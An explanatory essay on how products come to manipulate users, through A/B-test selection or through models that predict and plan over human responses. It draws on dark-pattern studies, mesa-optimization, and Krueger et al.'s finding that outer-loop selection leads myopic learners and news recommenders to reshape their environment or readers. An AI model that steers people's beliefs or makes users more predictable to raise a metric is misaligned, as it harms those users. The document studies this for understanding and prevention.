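# How software comes to steer its users: experimentation pipelines and models that plan over human responses

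## Two ways a software product can come to steer its users

Software steers its users when it changes what they do, want or believe in a way that raises a metric, whether or not the change benefits them. The metric is usually a deployed metric, a number that a company measures on real users of a live product, such as clicks, return visits or, for a programming assistant, the share of suggested code edits that programmers accept. This can happen in two ways. A company can try many versions of a product and keep whichever raises the number, without anyone needing to understand why it works. Or a model inside the product, meaning a program that has learned from data, can predict how people will respond to its possible actions and choose among them on that basis. The results can look identical from outside until people catch on, when a fixed trick stops working but a system that predicts people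 can look for another.

### One checkout page, two histories

Suppose an online shop sells a delivery subscription for 10 dollars a month. At the last step of a purchase, customers see a wide orange button reading "Continue with free delivery", which starts the subscription. Below it, a thin grey link lets them pay without subscribing. Many customers press the button without noticing that they have subscribed.

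The page could have come from an experiment. The shop's designers drew up nineteen alternatives to the existing checkout page. Some were plain, some had pictures, and one put the two choices side by side in equal type. The shop showed each of the twenty designs to 50,000 randomly chosen visitors and counted subscriptions. On the old page, 2,000 visitors subscribed, or 4.0 percent. On the page with the orange button, 2,200 subscribed, or 4.4 percent, more than on any other, so the shop made it the checkout page for everybody. No program had any information about what customers would do, and the designer who drew the button may have only wanted a tidier layout.

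Now suppose the shop installs a model that writes a new version of the page for each visitor. The model receives the visitor's purchase history, device and local time, and estimates the chance that this visitor will subscribe for each page it could write. A plain page gets the highest estimate for a customer who reads everything and leaves when pressured. For a customer who shops at midnight on a phone and tends to press the biggest button, the highest estimate goes to a page identical to the one that won the test, with a wide orange button and a thin grey link underneath.

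A real dispute involved much the same design. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. According to the FTC, customers who wanted to buy without joining had to find a small blue text link, while a far more prominent button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them. When the trial opened in September 2025, the agency's lawyer told jurors that Amazon had made enrollment clearer, seen signups fall and then undone the changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. Amazon settled that same week, before the jury reached a verdict, for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds for what the FTC estimated at 35 million consumers. It also agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. Axios' *Amazon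 reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that the company admitted no guilt and maintained that it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

If the lawyer's account is right, the steering came from measuring signups and keeping the designs that scored well. But the complaint also cited a prediction in a draft internal memo that clearer enrollment would come as a "shock" to business performance. That is a forecast of how customers would behave, and the FTC alleged that executives acted on such forecasts when they slowed or avoided clearer designs. Steering by prediction is therefore older than software sophisticated enough to do the predicting. Employees can do it, and finding out where in a company it happens takes some care.

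### The experimentation pipeline

The shop's comparison of twenty pages is a larger version of an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The company randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the change, or a control group, which does not. It collects usage data over a set period, computes metrics, and runs a statistical test to see whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. Random assignment spreads big spenders and late-night users about equally across both groups, so the company can conclude that the change caused any difference beyond noise.

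In the checkout example, the difference is 0.4 percentage points. Its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is √(0.040 × 0.960 / 50,000 + 0.044 × 0.956 / 50,000), or about 0.13 points. The difference is a little over three standard errors, which chance would produce about once in six hundred comparisons. With nineteen challengers, the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is about 3 percent at most. The shop can be fairly sure that the orange button works, but the test doesn't show why.

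An experimentation pipeline is the people, software and rules by which a company proposes variants, tests them on users and keeps the winners. After someone proposes a change, software randomly assigns users to variants, which is difficult at scale. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports that technology companies run hundreds if not thousands of tests at once, each with millions of users, so the software must put a returning visitor back in the same group and keep each experiment's assignments independent of the others. The company then measures the results and decides by what practitioners call the overall evaluation criterion. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) treats a significant difference on this criterion as the sign that the altered feature had an effect.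 The company ships the winner, which becomes the baseline for the next round.

The choice of criterion strongly affects which design wins an experiment. If the criterion counts every subscription, including those from people who didn't want one but missed the grey link to decline, a confusing page can beat a clear one even when the experiment is run honestly.

Such a pipeline is a selection process that produces variants, measures their results and keeps the best. It provides data on how users respond to a variant only after they have been shown it. The company had no record that the orange button sells subscriptions until those 50,000 visitors saw it.

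### Planning, and learning without planning

Unlike the bare pipeline, the page-writing model contains a user model, which is a representation, inside a system, of how people would respond to different actions. Planning over users means choosing an action because a user model predicts that people's response to it will serve a goal. The pipeline picks the design d with the highest R(d), the subscription rate that the shop measured after showing d. For a visitor x, the page-writing model picks the d with the highest P(subscribe | x, d), which is a prediction available before anyone has seen d.

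A consequentialist agent is a system that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes and switches to other means when the usual ones stop working. The page-writing model may fall well short of this. If customers learn to distrust big buttons and the model's predictions never reflect that change, it will keep writing big buttons. A consequentialist agent trying to sell subscriptions would respond to a drop in sales by trying something else, such as an email reminder or a free month that renews automatically.

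A model can also steer people without predicting anything. Suppose the shop's model starts by writing pages more or less at random, and after every subscription a training program makes it more likely to write a similar page in similar circumstances. After millions of visitors, it shows late-night phone users an orange button with a countdown clock. This is reinforced behavior, meaning behavior that training has strengthened because it scored well. It may depend on cues about the user, here the hour and the phone, without any prediction of consequences. The model has learned to write a page like d for a visitor like x, and this rule, π(d | x), has no prediction term P.

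This differs from the A/B test among finished designs, which leaves a single page for everyone and no software that adapts to the visitor. It also differs from planning, since the model does not work out what the midnight shopper would do if the page were plain. It shows the clock at midnight because doing so was rewarded in training. The behavior comes from trying options, measuring the results and keeping what works, as the winning page did, but it fits the page to the person, as a planner would. As long as customers behave as they did during training, an observer who sees only the pages cannot distinguish it from planning.

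### What counts as an optimizer

AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, have argued over where to draw this line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and found the cap. By this standard, the checkout page that won the test isn't an optimizer either, because the optimizing happened in the pipeline around it.

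A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, and training it is a search through settings of those numbers. The training algorithm is therefore an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. The network it finds may run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". The shop's planning model is an optimizer whether its search came from training or was written by an engineer, but it is a mesa-optimizer only if the search came from training.

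The distinction matters because each optimizer has its own objective, and programmers specify only the base optimizer's. In the paper's example, a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may end up seeking doors or seeking red things, and in those mazes the two look the same. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Likewise, a checkout model that searches could emerge from training with the objective of getting subscriptions, or of getting users to press the largest button.

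"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares machine learning with evolution and notes that most living things are not mesa-optimizers. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas humans plan, and some plan not to have children. The paper suggested that most neural networks of 2019 were closer to plants, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which was likely to produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". That phrase fairly describes reinforced behavior. The paper predicted that networks that search would become more likely under certain conditions, including varied tasks and a need to predict people.

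Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, objected that "optimizer" lumps two things together. In *Selection vs Control* (2019) he takes simulated annealing as the model case of selection: the algorithm builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it, and tries again many times over. It can try any candidate, one trial does not alter the worth of the next, and only the final output matters. A filter that accepts some items and rejects others is selection in its weakest form. Natural selection is a far stronger one because it repeats. (A commenter protested that evolution fails most of this checklist, since organisms make up one another's environment. The same worry applies to a company whose past experiments have already taught its customers what to ignore.)

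Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and a means of steering and must correct its course during its only flight. A thermostat is also a controller, and so is a plant, which he likens to a very complicated thermostat with no target temperature written down inside it. A chess program combines control and selection. It must play each game well in a single attempt, which is control, and it does so by searching through a great many possible moves, which is selection. Demski considers putting selection inside a controller the best way known to build powerful controllers.

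In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards and keeps the reward from each choice. The player's choices don't change the options, but Demski still counts the problem as control because every choice affects the total reward. A fixed-length A/B test accepts that some customers will see bad pages in order to gain information, so it resembles selection. A shop that shifts traffic toward the leading design during the test is solving a bandit problem. Demski also doubted that anyone would want to train a neural network live on a website's visitors, as the imaginary shop with the countdown clocks did, because training can make performance much worse for a while before improving it.

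The two accounts differ on systems that hit a target without searching. Hubinger and colleagues don't count the thermostat or the plant as optimizers, nor the missile if it steers by formula. Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before search appears. The 2019 paper defines optimization by internal structure, whereas one judges a controller from outside, by how well it does its job. In a reply beneath *Selection vs Control*, one of the 2019 paper's authors endorsed the distinction and explained the narrower choice. A system that searches should still find high-scoring outputs in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas a controller seems likelier to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument and conceded that the group had found no working definition based purely on behavior, even though behavior is what causes the harm. By the end, Demski suspected that selection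 and control might be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused.

The reinforced checkout model falls into this gap. It doesn't optimize for anything under the 2019 definition, but it may be quite a capable controller in Demski's terms. The customer loses the same 10 dollars either way, but the classification affects how we predict what the model will do once the clock no longer works.

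### Four questions for any case

Designers proposed the changes in the A/B story, and the model wrote the pages in the other two. The proposer matters even when a fair experiment determines which design is used, because twenty designs by someone who knows how people overlook small print give the experiment different options than twenty made without trying to exploit such habits. Language models, programs that produce text, have begun to take over this step. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents one that generates strategies for testing in industrial recommendation systems. In its offline evaluation, the agent averaged 8.1, against 6.7 for the best language model working alone. These scores rate the proposals on qualities such as correctness and novelty, so they are little guide to how the strategies would affect users.

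The two ways differ in whether information about users enters after measurement, or before it, through prediction. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), a reply to Demski, illustrates the difference with someone who wants to find the heaviest rock in a pile that does not outweigh a reference stone. They can compare the rocks on a balance, or they can weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The first method assumes only that the balance works. The spreadsheet can be wrong in many ways, but one can prepare it before knowing the task and reuse it for other tasks. An A/B test is like the balance and a user model is like the spreadsheet, so a shop with a good user model for selling subscriptions could also use it for insurance or donations.

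Companies have started to use models that predict users' responses inside their experimentation pipelines. At Amazon, Benomar and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built simulated customers from a language model and anonymized records of real behavior, then had them predict the outcomes of 40 A/B tests. Their best configuration got the direction of the effect right 75 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the metric, compared with an average of 50 percent for random guessing. They recommend the method for screening ideas before a real experiment. At Spotify, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when language models standing in for people can recover the true effect of a change. They call it unrealistic to expect the models' responses to match the human ones in distribution,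 but show that weaker conditions suffice if the models' responses are calibrated against human data. A company that screens designs this way combines measurement with prediction. It still tests designs on real customers, but those predicted to fail never reach them, so predicted reactions partly decide what gets built.

*Over what horizon are effects credited?* The horizon is how far into the future an action's effects still count toward its score. A system with a one-step horizon is called myopic. If the shop counts subscriptions at the moment of purchase, the orange button's score doesn't drop when a customer discovers the charge in March and cancels. Counting paid months over a year would lower the score. But it would also reward the shop for making cancellation difficult, as the FTC accused Amazon of doing with a process the company had named "Iliad". A longer horizon is therefore not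 necessarily better for customers. One product can also have several horizons. The outer loop, which chooses among models or configurations by their results, may use yearly revenue, while the inner loop, in which one model learns or acts between those choices, uses the next click.

*If users' responses changed and all testing and training stopped, would the software's behavior change?* Suppose customers stop falling for countdown clocks overnight, and the shop does no further testing or training. The version that won the A/B test stays the same. The reinforced model keeps showing clocks to midnight shoppers, because it chooses pages based on cues and the cues haven't changed. The planning model changes its pages if its user model gets information about the new responses, for example from the day's sales figures, which it might read while it works.

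That proviso weakens the test, since a planner with outdated information will carry on just like the reinforced model. A reinforced model may also change course without forecasting anything, if training gave it a fallback such as showing a clock to anyone who has ignored the button twice. Causal definitions of agency build on the same idea as the test, that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The strongest evidence of planning would be the model using a means that training never rewarded. If the buttons failed and the shop's model began to slow down ordinary deliveries so that the subscription looked better, a learned rule about buttons and clocks would not explain it.

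## Bing's advertising headlines: human ideas filtered by experiments

*The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a change that an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested in 2012. The idea was to lengthen each ad's headline by adding the first line of the smaller text below it. This would have taken an engineer a few days, but it was one of hundreds of ideas, and program managers considered it a low priority. It sat for more than six months, until an engineer saw that the code would take little effort to write and launched an A/B test.

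Within hours, the new headlines raised revenue so much that they triggered an automatic alert. Such alerts usually indicate a bug such as double billing, but this time revenue really had risen by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting the main measures of users' experience. It was the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. A single experiment can overstate an effect, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that Microsoft replicated this one several times over a long period.

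The managers who ranked the idea knew the product well but failed to foresee its effect. Microsoft could also collect the revenue without anyone understanding the effect afterwards. Longer headlines may have told people more about what they would find, or they may just have attracted more clicks.

This story calls for some caution because Ron Kohavi headed experimentation at Microsoft when he told it, and it makes experiments look good and managers look bad. Bing also runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and according to the textbook, a simple change with so large an effect turns up only once every few years. The results of ordinary ideas are therefore better evidence of how well people predict what will work.

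### How often tested ideas work

Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10 to 20 percent of experiments at Google and Bing generate positive results. Across Microsoft, a third of experiments are effective, a third are neutral and a third have negative results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu collect similar figures from other companies. A product director at the messaging company Slack said that about 30 percent of its experiments on making money succeed, and one author wrote that Netflix considers 90 percent of the things it tries wrong.

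When an idea at Microsoft had a measurable effect, it was about as likely to be harmful as helpful. Most of these ideas presumably had a backer who expected them to help, so backers were about as accurate as chance in predicting the direction of the effect.

Some ideas that win their experiments have no real effect. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) shows how to estimate their share. Let π be the share of all tested ideas that have no real effect. Under the usual settings, an idea with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing as a significant improvement, and an idea that works has an 80 percent chance of being detected. The share of winners that are false is then 0.025π / (0.025π + 0.8(1 − π)). If one idea in ten works, π is 0.9 and about 22 percent of the winners are false. If a third of ideas work, the figure is about 6 percent. The paper treats published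 success rates as rough estimates because the true rates are unknown.

A company can still make steady progress this way, because testing filters out most of its bad ideas and a useless change that gets through usually does little harm.

### What picking the best of twenty is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much selection can achieve without foresight. A company tests 20 variants of a product whose true effects on a metric average zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 percent of the metric's current value. About half the variants would therefore do harm. Measurement noise has the same standard deviation, which raises the standard deviation of the measured effects to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 percent. The largest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking variant has a measured effect of about 1.87 ×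 0.71, or +1.3 percent.

Its expected true effect is about half the measured effect, or about +0.66 percent. A variant can come top because it is good or because it happened to get an unusually willing group of users, and usually both contribute. In this model, the expected true effect is the measured effect multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from real differences, which is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²), or one half. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

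Suppose the company ships the winner and repeats the process with 20 new variants each time, for fifty rounds in total. The metric grows by about 39 percent (1.0066⁵⁰ ≈ 1.39). Compounding the measured gains instead would give an estimate of 93 percent.

This assumes that the effects and the noise are independent and follow bell curves, that designers still have equally varied ideas in the fiftieth round, that old gains last, and that the company always ships the variant that scores highest. It also requires about a million visitors per variant to get the noise down to 0.5 percent on a checkout page where 4 percent of visitors subscribe. With 50,000 per variant, as at the imaginary shop, the winner would appear to gain about 4.2 percent but really gain only 0.2 percent.

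Real gains are somewhat smaller than the model's, but of the same order. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) cites 250 experiments on Airbnb's search that together raised conversion, the share of visitors who book, by 6 percent in a year and a half. The model would give 8.6 percent for 250 variants. The average successful experiment at Airbnb added 0.3 percent, which implies about twenty successes. At Bing, effects rarely exceed 0.3 percent.

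The same paper describes an extreme case of the winner's curse. A 2023 article reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55 percent, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the website of SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park, and on two sites of the Norwegian retailer Coop, each time with over two thousand times as many users. The estimated effects were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

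Companies can correct for this by testing winners again. Bing's search relevance team aims to improve one metric by 2 percent a year, and it counts only the gain that a finished change shows in a new experiment. Kohavi and Chen propose running selected experiments for longer instead, which takes fewer resources.

### When one of the variants is manipulative

The orange button at the imaginary shop raised subscriptions by a tenth, which is so large by these standards that practitioners would first suspect an error. But some designs do have effects of that size or larger, and many of them work by confusing people or wearing them down.

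Dark patterns are interfaces that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well they work on large samples of American adults. In the first experiment, participants answered a survey about privacy and then read that they had a place in an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee later. The researchers randomly varied how hard it was to refuse:

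| Version | What participants saw | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Plain buttons to accept or decline | 11.3% |
| Mild | "Accept" marked as recommended, with refusal behind "other options" and a request for a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The mild version, plus screens of information with a forced wait and a confusing last question | 41.9% |

Differences like these stand out clearly from the noise that makes ordinary experiments demanding. With 400 visitors per version, the mild design would typically beat the plain one by about five standard errors. Tested against nineteen ordinary changes to color and spacing, it would almost always win. Shoppers with their own money at stake may be harder to push than people finishing a survey, but even a tenth of the effect would be much larger than a typical improvement.

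The selection rule does not screen out confusing designs, because a subscription from someone who misread the question counts in full. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate users. A pipeline can produce the same interface without the designers knowing its effect. A designer may shorten a label to save space, and the shorter label may win the experiment because people misunderstand it.

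Experiments also filter out manipulative techniques that don't work. In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested techniques separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while messages urging people to act now did not increase purchases. A shop that tested a countdown clock on those participants would have dropped it because it didn't increase sales, rather than because it was manipulative.

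Experiments can only select from designs that people propose, but a manipulative design can emerge from a series of small proposals. If each round includes a page with a slightly fainter link for declining, and the fainter link wins each time, the company can end up with an almost invisible link through changes that each looked trivial.

### What the employees foresaw

The designers and engineers who propose these changes predict how users will respond and plan accordingly. One could therefore argue that the steering in the Bing case came from them.

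Greg Linden, an Amazon employee, built a prototype that recommended products based on what a customer had already put in the shopping cart. A marketing senior vice-president opposed it because he thought it would distract people from checking out, and Linden was ordered to stop. Linden ran an experiment anyway. The feature won by such a wide margin, he later wrote, that not having it live was costing Amazon noticeable money, and the company launched it. Linden's prediction about customers led to a good feature, but Amazon needed the experiment to find out whether he or the vice-president was right.

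The model of twenty variants can separate the two contributions. If the average true effect of the proposals is *m* instead of zero, a company that ships a random proposal untested gains *m* on average, and a company that tests twenty and ships the best gains *m* plus 0.66 percent. Foresight about whether a change will help or harm therefore affects the gain through *m*. Microsoft had equal numbers of helpful and harmful changes, which suggests that *m* was close to zero there.

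This somewhat understates what the employees contribute. Random changes to Bing's code would mostly break it, so proposals that help as often as they hurt already reflect considerable knowledge of software and people. Employees also affect how varied the proposals are, and in the model the gain from selection grows with that variety. Someone who knows how readily people press a recommended button can propose a design with a much larger effect than a new shade of blue.

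Still, the pipeline can work with very little foresight. Google once tested 41 shades of blue on its search results pages, which required hardly any theory of how users behave. Google doesn't publish the results of individual changes, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that its color adjustments substantially increased engagement. Similar adjustments at Bing were worth more than $10 million a year. Language-model agents can also propose the changes, as they now do for YouTube's recommender.

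Microsoft also spent more than $25 million on showing content from Facebook and Twitter beside Bing's search results, confident that it would help. It abandoned the effort after two years of experiments found no significant benefit.

People do better at predicting how large effects usually are. Before the results of the Coop button tests were available, Kohavi and colleagues asked practitioners to guess the effect of rounded corners. Among the 87 with experience of more than ten A/B tests, the median guess was 0.1 percent and the highest was 8.2 percent, far below the published 55 percent. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about forecasting skill in general, but it suggests that experienced people know most changes do little. That knowledge would not have helped Bing's managers identify the one headline change that had a large effect, and it may be why they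 ranked it so low.

At Bing, an employee thought of the longer headline and perhaps expected it to help. Managers gave it low priority, which delayed it. The engineer acted because the code took little work to write, and the company learned what the change was worth from the experiment. The story doesn't show that managers rank ideas badly in general, since nobody retells the cases in which they shelved an idea that really was worthless.

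### Guardrail metrics

Employees have more control over the result when they decide what the experiment will measure. Bing's long-term goals include a larger share of all searches and more advertising revenue. Kohavi and Thomke point out that *worse* search results would advance both goals for a while, since people who can't find what they want search again and click on more ads, but eventually they would switch to another search engine. Bing therefore chose to minimize the number of queries per task or session and maximize the number of tasks or sessions. These measures improve when users find what they need and come back.

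Its overall criterion weighs revenue against such measures, but in any weighted sum a large enough gain in revenue can outweigh some damage elsewhere. With a guardrail metric, the company limits how far a quantity it wants to protect may deteriorate, and blocks or reviews any variant that exceeds the limit, however well that variant does on the main metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give software crashes as an example. The pipeline still picks the design d with the highest measured result R(d), but only from the designs for which the harm H(d) stays below the limit.

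When an experiment trips a guardrail, people often decide whether to stop it. According to InfoQ (2021), Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month, and after review the company stops roughly five of them. The guardrail's limit has to be loose enough that noise doesn't constantly trigger it and tight enough to catch real damage. Spotify advises companies to set the limit at the smallest deterioration that would matter to their users. Spotify also cites its own rollback rate of 42 percent as a sign that its experimentation program is working as designed.

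A guardrail metric detects only harm that someone thought to measure and that appears during the weeks the experiment lasts. A company can also launch a change despite people's misgivings that no metric captures, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's study, the aggressive version of the manipulative design raised acceptance to 41.9 percent but provoked a strong backlash among participants. The mild version more than doubled acceptance, to 25.8 percent, without such a backlash. A company with a guardrail on complaints would probably have rejected the aggressive version and shipped the mild one. Among manipulative designs, such a guardrail favors the ones that people don't notice or don't mind enough to complain about.

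## A myopic recommender inside population-based training

Bing's experiments compared designs that stayed the same while Microsoft measured them. A company can also select among models that keep learning during the comparison, and the selection can then reward effects on users that each model's own training does not reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with myopic learners, whose training rewarded each action only for its immediate result. When the researchers put these learners inside an outer loop that copied the best performers, many began to give up immediate reward for better conditions later. In a simulated news service, adding the same kind of outer loop made readers' interests drift faster and further, even though the metric did not change.

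### Better predictions or more predictable readers

Suppose a news service scores its recommender by how accurately it predicts which article a reader will click. The score can rise because the predictions get better or because the readers become easier to predict. When a model's own behavior changes the data it receives, Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift.

The shift can affect who the readers are or what they like. A service that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones. People who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more believable the next time, so they may also click more readily on similar stories. Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions also changes its own data, because drivers brake and fewer crashes happen, as intended. The news service wanted better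 predictions about its existing readers, but replacing or changing those readers can raise its accuracy score just as well.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

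For example, if some types of reader are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. Ordinary training may hide this incentive because it scores each recommendation on a single click and ignores who comes back the next day. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many recommendations can reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, because learning which articles drive people away may be too hard. A company whose recommender behaves well therefore can't tell whether the incentive is absent or hidden, and an apparently harmless change to the training setup could reveal it.

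### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues used. They wanted a cheaper way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model trains, such as how far each example moves its parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own starting parameters and settings.
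2. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, a program scores every learner on the metric that the developers care about.
3. The program overwrites the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, including both their parameters and their settings.
4. It randomly perturbs settings, in the original version by multiplying them by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes until the next scoring.

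The training between scorings is the inner loop, and the scoring and copying are the outer loop. Most methods for tuning settings influence what a model learns only indirectly. Population-based training also copies the parameters many times in a single training run, so a behavior that one learner has acquired can spread directly to others.

### A game against one's own last move

To find out when an outer loop reveals an incentive, Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. In one of them, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move. It can't observe that move, and its rewards are:

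| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | +1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did on the previous step, cooperating gives it 1/2 less reward now than defecting would, but 1 more on the next step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. If a steady cooperator switches permanently to defecting, it gains 1/2 on the first step, loses that gain on the second, and falls another 1/2 behind on every step after that.

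An agent passes this test if it mostly defects. Defecting stands for doing the immediate job, whereas cooperating stands for changing the environment to make later rewards easier to get.

The two loops can favor opposite behavior. If an agent cooperates now with probability *p* and cooperated on the previous step with probability *q*, its expected reward is *q* − *p*/2 − 1/2. Myopic training adjusts only the current action, so it treats *q* as fixed. Raising *p* then always lowers the reward, and training pushes the agent toward defection. But if a learner's cooperation rate has been stable for a few steps, *q* is about equal to *p*, and the expected reward becomes (*p* − 1)/2, which rises with *p*. When the outer loop compares learners with different cooperation rates, the more cooperative ones therefore tend to score higher, and it copies them.

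The inner loop used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, and gave later rewards no weight. These learners almost always passed on their own but often failed with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy, and a short interval gives the inner loop less time to train the cooperation away.

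The other unit test used prediction instead of a game. The learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best immediate guess is zero for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other on the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, so it lowers the error in the long run if it removes more variance than that. Plain learners again passed, but learners in the outer loop often guessed above 0.5.

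### Cooperation with an interval of one

In the game, agents learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop scored them on one reward, just as the inner loop did. A longer horizon in the outer loop therefore does not fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues attribute the single-step result to a correlation between an agent's past and current actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its current reward tends to be higher, even though cooperating now lowered it.

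They illustrate the mechanism with five agents that only the outer loop changes. All five are cooperating when the first switches to defecting. They follow the example for two steps and conclude that the cycle repeats. Following the reward table further shows the defection dying out:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
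| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, +1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 over agent 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 1, which changes nothing |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

From the sixth step on, all five cooperated. The first defector's bonus lasted just long enough for it to be copied once, and then both defectors scored below the rest. The outer loop restored cooperation without any information about the future.

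Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effects of a long horizon from those of correlation. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusts parameters to raise total reward over the whole interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the long horizon caused the cooperation.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The researchers gave later rewards no weight and had the agent act at random a tenth of the time. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the estimates would be the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But its moves come in streaks,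 so cooperating mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defecting mostly follows defection and earns −1/2. The estimates can therefore end up nearly equal, and the agent keeps returning to cooperation.

The agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in their main text, but only 10 of all 30 runs failed to produce myopic behavior. Each run also had an artificial start, with the previous move set to cooperation and a made-up memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it is weak evidence about how often non-myopic behavior arises in practice.

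### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then tested whether the outer loop has the same effect on a recommender. Their simulated service has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty, which determines how often such readers turn up, and a set of interests, which determines what they click. At every step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The simulation then updates the loyalty *g* of that type of reader, and its interest *W* in the top article:

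*g* ← *g* + 0.03 *W*, and *W* ← *W* + 0.003

It also rescales the reader's interests, so that a stronger interest in one topic means weaker interests in the others. Suppose a type of reader starts equally interested in all ten topics, which makes each interest about 0.32. After one recommendation, such readers become about 1 percent more common relative to every other type, and their interest in the recommended topic grows by just under 1 percent. These changes add up over hundreds of steps, and the service typically ended with a single type of reader.

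The recommender is a small neural network that learns from each click to predict the next one, but it doesn't predict how a recommendation will change the reader. In each of 20 trials, each of 20 recommenders ran on its own copy of the service, and all the copies began with identical readers. Every 10 steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, without perturbing any settings. For comparison, the researchers ran matching trials without the copying.

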